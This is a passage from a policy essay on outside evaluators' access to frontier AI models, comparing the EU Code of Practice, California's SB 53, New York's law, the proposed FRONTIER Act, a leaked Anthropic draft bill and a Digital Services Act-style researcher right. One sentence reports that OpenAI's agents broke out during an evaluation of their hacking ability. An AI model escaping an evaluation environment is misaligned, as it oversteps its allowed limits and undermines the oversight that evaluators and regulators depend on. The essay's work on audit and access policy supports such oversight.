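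The Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, could give scientists more access. For their riskiest models, signatories promise an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access after release, including to the model's reasoning and to a helpful-only version if one exists. They also promise not to punish evaluators who follow the rules on security and disclosure, which closely resembles the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. But a company could argue that a handful of invited firms is adequate, and none of the research programmes described earlier advertises a helpful-only model.

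The Code says that "appropriate" access for pre-release evaluations may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their three access levels, so a company that prefers the lowest level can argue that it has complied.

#### California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. A company that redacts either document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore tell roughly what is missing, but the law creates no routine check on whether the redactions were justified.

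California's law requires only some incidents to be reported. Goyal and colleagues report that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger mandatory reporting, because the law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents broke out during an evaluation of their hacking ability. New York's law follows California's in most respects but shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

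#### The proposals in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925, would go much further by requiring every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. The developer could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety framework was good enough. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't rewrite the report before officials saw it. The verifier would also have to disclose any important limits on its access and certify that it had left nothing material out.

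Under the FRONTIER Act, the public would get a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. If federal officials or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction went too far, they could request a review, and the official in charge could read the full report in private before deciding. No such review is available for the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic. Even under the Act, a scientist who suspected an excessive redaction could not request a review, and the verifiers' reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

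The rules for the yearly audit are less clear. One clause gives officials a redacted audit report, while another requires developers to send the government an unredacted copy of anything they publish in redacted form. Congress would need to settle which applies.

The bill would also stop states from regulating the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California and New York laws and an Illinois law as targets. A broader draft could also override state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Federal audits would probably be more useful to the public than the state disclosures they replaced, but they would take time to arrive, because verification would become compulsory a year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take on the work.

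Anthropic's own draft AI safety bill leaked in October. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and that companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

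#### A right for researchers

The Digital Services Act shows that a law can give access to scientists who have no contract with a company. A researcher who wants to study how a social network recommends videos about self-harm, for example, applies to a national regulator. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the result and can keep the data secure. It then orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can object if providing the data would expose trade secrets or create a serious security problem, but it has to suggest another way to answer the question. The researcher must make the results available to the public free of charge.

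This right covers platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. Designation would help researchers study how that feature affects the public, but it wouldn't entitle them to the model's weights. Companies may also resist. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data under a related rule.

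A similar right for AI models would need stricter security, because a helpful-only model is more dangerous than a set of recommendation records. The regulator could approve the researcher and the research question, and the company could choose whether to provide access through a research API, an enclave or a desk in its offices. The company would keep its weights, but it could no longer turn down a qualified researcher because it expected unwelcome findings.
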